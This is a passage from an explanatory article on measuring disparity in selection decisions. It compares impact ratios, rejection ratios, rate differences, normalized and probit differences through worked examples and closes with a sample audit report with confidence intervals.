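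Reporting the impact ratio alongside the percentage-point gap works well only when positive decisions are rare. If an employer hires 1% of protected applicants and 3% of others, the small gap puts the alarming impact ratio of 0.33 in context. If it hires 97% and 99%, neither figure suggests a need to act, although protected applicants are three times as likely to be rejected. The paper cites a more extreme case, an employment test that 98.60% of minority applicants and 99.95% of white applicants passed. The impact ratio is 0.99 and the gap is 1.35 points, but minority applicants failed 28 times as often. In 1987 a federal appeals court, in *Black v. City of Akron*, rejected the argument that comparisons in employment cases should be based on failure rates.

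### Where the rate difference fails

The rate difference converts directly into numbers of people, and it is the same size whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. But the simulation showed that it can't get very large when nearly everyone gets the same decision. If 90% of decisions are positive and the protected group makes up 90% of the people, the difference can't exceed 0.11.

A fixed threshold for the difference can also miss a large disparity when positive decisions are rare. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows a common research convention that a difference below 0.1 is broadly acceptable. By that standard, hiring 9% of the regular group and nobody from the protected group would be acceptable.

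The direction of change can mislead too. Scanlan reproduces figures from Morita and colleagues' study of a rule that required pupils to be vaccinated against hepatitis B to enter school. In the table, vaccination is the positive outcome and black pupils are the protected group.

| | Fifth grade, before | Fifth grade, after | Ninth grade, before | Ninth grade, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pupils vaccinated | 8% | 46% | 46% | 89% |
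| Black pupils vaccinated | 3% | 33% | 32% | 84% |
| Rate difference | 5 points | 13 points | 14 points | 5 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Rejection ratio | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| Odds ratio | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Probit difference | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The rule made the rate difference much larger in fifth grade and much smaller in ninth, mostly because the two grades started at different rates. Fifth-grade rates rose from near zero to the middle of the scale, where the difference between groups can be largest. Ninth-grade rates rose from the middle towards 100%, where the difference can't be as large. The impact ratio improved in both grades, and the rejection ratio worsened in both.

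The difference is still correct as a count. After the rule, 13 more of every hundred black fifth-graders were unvaccinated than would have been at the white rate, compared with 5 before. A clinic needs that figure to plan how many doses to order, but it doesn't show whether the rule reduced the obstacles black pupils faced.

### What the normalized difference really compares

The normalized difference is supposed to solve the problem by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible. But when there are no more places than regular applicants, it is simply 1 minus elift, as the algebra of the simulation showed. The opposite case works in a similar way. Here *m* is again the overall positive rate and *q* the protected group's share of applicants. When *m* is more than 1 − *q*, the largest possible gap is (1 − *m*) / *q*, and *r* − *m* equals *q*(*r* − *p*), so

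normalized difference = (*r* − *p*)*q* / (1 − *m*) = (*r* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) = 1 − (1 − *r*) / (1 − *m*)

This is 1 minus the regular group's rejection rate divided by the overall rejection rate.

The recommended alternative to ratios is itself a ratio. It compares selections when places are scarce and rejections when there are more places than regular applicants. That is why it was 0.5 both for the employer that hired 1% and 3% of the two groups and for the one that hired 97% and 99%. Anyone who thinks 0.33 exaggerates the two-point gap between 1% and 3% has the same reason to doubt 0.5.

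Like elift, the normalized difference depends on each group's share of applicants. If 20% of protected applicants and 30% of the others are selected, it is 0.31 when the protected group makes up 10% of applicants and 0.11 when it makes up 90%. It measures only how close the outcome came to the worst possible one for that number of places and mix of applicants.

The identity can recover rates that a paper leaves out. Žliobaitė reports the overall positive rate, the rate difference and the normalized difference for several models trained on the Adult census data, where the positive outcome is a high income. Multiplying the overall rate by 1 minus the normalized difference gives the rate for women, and adding the rate difference gives the rate for men. The last two rows use naive Bayes, a simple model. The second was trained on data in which some men's high incomes were relabelled as low and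 the same number of women's low incomes were relabelled as high.

| | Overall positive rate | Women | Men | Rate difference | Normalized difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incomes | 24.7% | 11.3% | 31.2% | 19.9 points | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Model using sex as an input | 15.4% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 13.5 points | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Model with relabelled training data | 15.4% | 10.8% | 17.6% | 6.8 points | 0.30 | 0.61 |

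As with the earlier model trained on these data, the rate difference falls between the first two rows while the other two measures get worse. All three improve between the last two rows.

The last two rows had to agree because they have the same overall positive rate and the same mix of men and women. Once *m* and *q* are fixed, *r* equals (*m* − *qp*) / (1 − *q*), so a lower rate for the protected group always means a higher rate for the regular group, which moves every measure further from equality. The six measures can rank two systems differently only if the systems select different shares of people or face different mixes of applicants. An auditor who has the underlying scores can therefore avoid much of the argument by comparing two systems on the same applicants, with each system selecting the same number.

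### When to use the probit difference

The probit difference is 0.45 for rates of 1% and 3%, 0.05 for 49% and 51%, and 0.45 again for 97% and 99%. Its main advantage is that moving the cut-off doesn't change it if both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

In the vaccination data it fell by 0.13 in both grades, while the rate difference gave opposite results for the two grades. The fall in both grades is more plausible, because a rule that applies to every pupil should reduce the effect of the circumstances that kept black pupils unvaccinated. The odds ratio, which rests on a different assumption about the scores, also improved in both grades.

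However, this assumption fails in an ordinary setting, when employers hire in stages. Scanlan acknowledges that some distributions are only part of a bell curve, and the scores of applicants who pass a first round are an example. Suppose applicants' test scores follow bell curves whose means are 0.5 standard deviations apart. The first round passes half of the regular group and 31% of the protected group. The second round applies a higher cut-off to the same scores and passes half of the remaining regular applicants and 39% of the remaining protected applicants. The probit difference falls from 0.5 in the first round to 0.28 in the second, although the employer has only raised the cut-off.

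It also has no finite value if a group's selection rate is 0% or 100%, and most audit readers will get little from "0.28 standard deviations". It works best for checking trends, as with the twenty years of mortgage denials.

### Do other difference measures hold steady?

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) calculated six difference measures for every possible way to divide 56 imaginary people by group, decision and true class, such as whether a borrower would in fact repay. There are 553,270,671 ways to distribute 56 people among the eight resulting categories.

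The six measures include the rate difference, under the name statistical parity, and equal opportunity, which compares selection rates only among people whose true class is positive. All six behaved differently as the share of truly positive people changed. The rate difference and the difference in accuracy were the steadiest, with a nearly constant chance of being exactly zero. Equal opportunity could take only a few values when few people were truly positive. With one such person in each group, for example, it can only be −1, 0 or 1.

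Imbalance can therefore affect differences too, but the imbalance in this study is in the true classes, not the decisions. The researchers treat every way of filling the boxes as equally likely. Each table with a given share of people selected is matched by one with the same share rejected, so on average half of everyone is selected, however rare the truly positive people are. The study therefore doesn't isolate what happens when an employer selects 2% of applicants. It also can't show whether differences are better than ratios, because it includes no ratios. The researchers chose differences partly on Žliobaitė's advice.

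They also trained six kinds of model on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult data, varying the share with high incomes from 1% to 99%. The rate difference was again among the most stable measures. Some of that stability may come from the shrinking gap. When 1% of people had high incomes, the random forest identified only 2.9% of them. It presumably predicted a high income for hardly anyone, and two rates close to zero can't be far apart.

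### Why the two ratios belong together

The impact ratio and the rejection ratio are much more informative as a pair. Rearranging their earlier formulas gives the gap in terms of either one:

*r* − *p* = *r* × (1 − impact ratio)

*r* − *p* = (1 − *r*) × (rejection ratio − 1)

Suppose the protected group does worse than the regular group in two successive years, but both ratios are closer to 1 in the second year. If the regular group's selection rate fell, the first line shows that the gap shrank, because both factors did. If the rate rose, the second line shows the same. The odds ratio, which is the impact ratio divided by the rejection ratio, must also move closer to 1. The probit difference must move closer to 0, and so must the normalized difference if the mix of applicants is unchanged.

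When both ratios improve, switching to another of these measures cannot reverse the conclusion. The same is true when both get worse, as they did for black mortgage applicants between 2004 and 2008. When the two ratios move in opposite directions, as in the vaccination data, the conclusion depends on the measure, and auditors should say so.

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *r* gives a second benefit:

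*r* = (rejection ratio − 1) / (rejection ratio − impact ratio)

For the imaginary employer with 1,000 applicants, the regular group's selection rate is (1.143 − 1) / (1.143 − 0.667), or 30%. Readers can work out both selection rates from the two ratios, apart from rounding, but they can't tell from the impact ratio of 0.67 alone whether the employer hired 30% of the regular group or 3%.

### A worked audit report

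That employer selected 180 of 600 regular applicants and 80 of 400 protected applicants. A short report could look like this:

| Figure | Result | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, regular group | 180 of 600 | | How many people do the figures rest on? |
| Selected, protected group | 80 of 400 | | |
| Selection rate, regular group | 30% | 26% to 34% | How often does each group succeed? |
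| Selection rate, protected group | 20% | 16% to 24% | |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.53 to 0.84 | How do one applicant's chances compare with another's? |
| Rejection ratio | 1.14 | 1.06 to 1.23 | How much more often does the employer turn protected applicants away? |
| Rate difference | 10 points | 4.6 to 15.4 points | How many selections are missing per 100 protected applicants? |

The rate difference implies that the employer selected 40 fewer protected applicants than it would have at the regular group's rate (interval about 19 to 61). The intervals for all three comparisons exclude equal selection rates, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

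It is less clear whether the employer fails the four-fifths rule. The observed ratio is below 0.8, but the interval extends to 0.84. *Same Model, Different People* marks a verdict as unsettled on sampling grounds when the interval contains the threshold. At the same selection rates, the employer would need about 1,600 applicants in total before the whole interval fell below 0.8. The interval for the rejection ratio, however, is entirely below the 1.25 threshold used in housing cases. An auditor who chooses a threshold after seeing the results can therefore also choose the verdict.

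The intervals treat these 1,000 applicants as a sample of how the employer usually hires. Someone who only wants to know what happened to these applicants doesn't need the intervals, because the counts are exact.

How to read an interval also depends on the purpose of the audit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has the auditor decide in advance what disparity is too large to accept, and distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for possible ones. A regulator about to accuse the employer would want the whole interval below 0.8, but part of it is above. A company checking its own software could reasonably investigate because so much of the interval is below 0.8. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) adds that even a precise interval does not determine what to do. Someone still has to choose between fixing the system, monitoring it, collecting more data and leaving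 it alone.

The table needs a caption that names the outcome and the group in the numerator, because readers need both to tell which direction is bad. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* calculates the same ratio for predictions of passing the bar exam, where a value below 0.8 is bad for minority applicants, and for predictions of loan default, where a value above 1 is bad.

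The auditor should also repeat the table for each job, since these exact totals can come from combining two jobs even when the employer treats the groups equally in each. If software ranks the applicants, the main table should use the employer's actual cut-off, with a few others for comparison. An odds ratio is worth adding alongside the selection rates when a statistical model has adjusted for qualifications.
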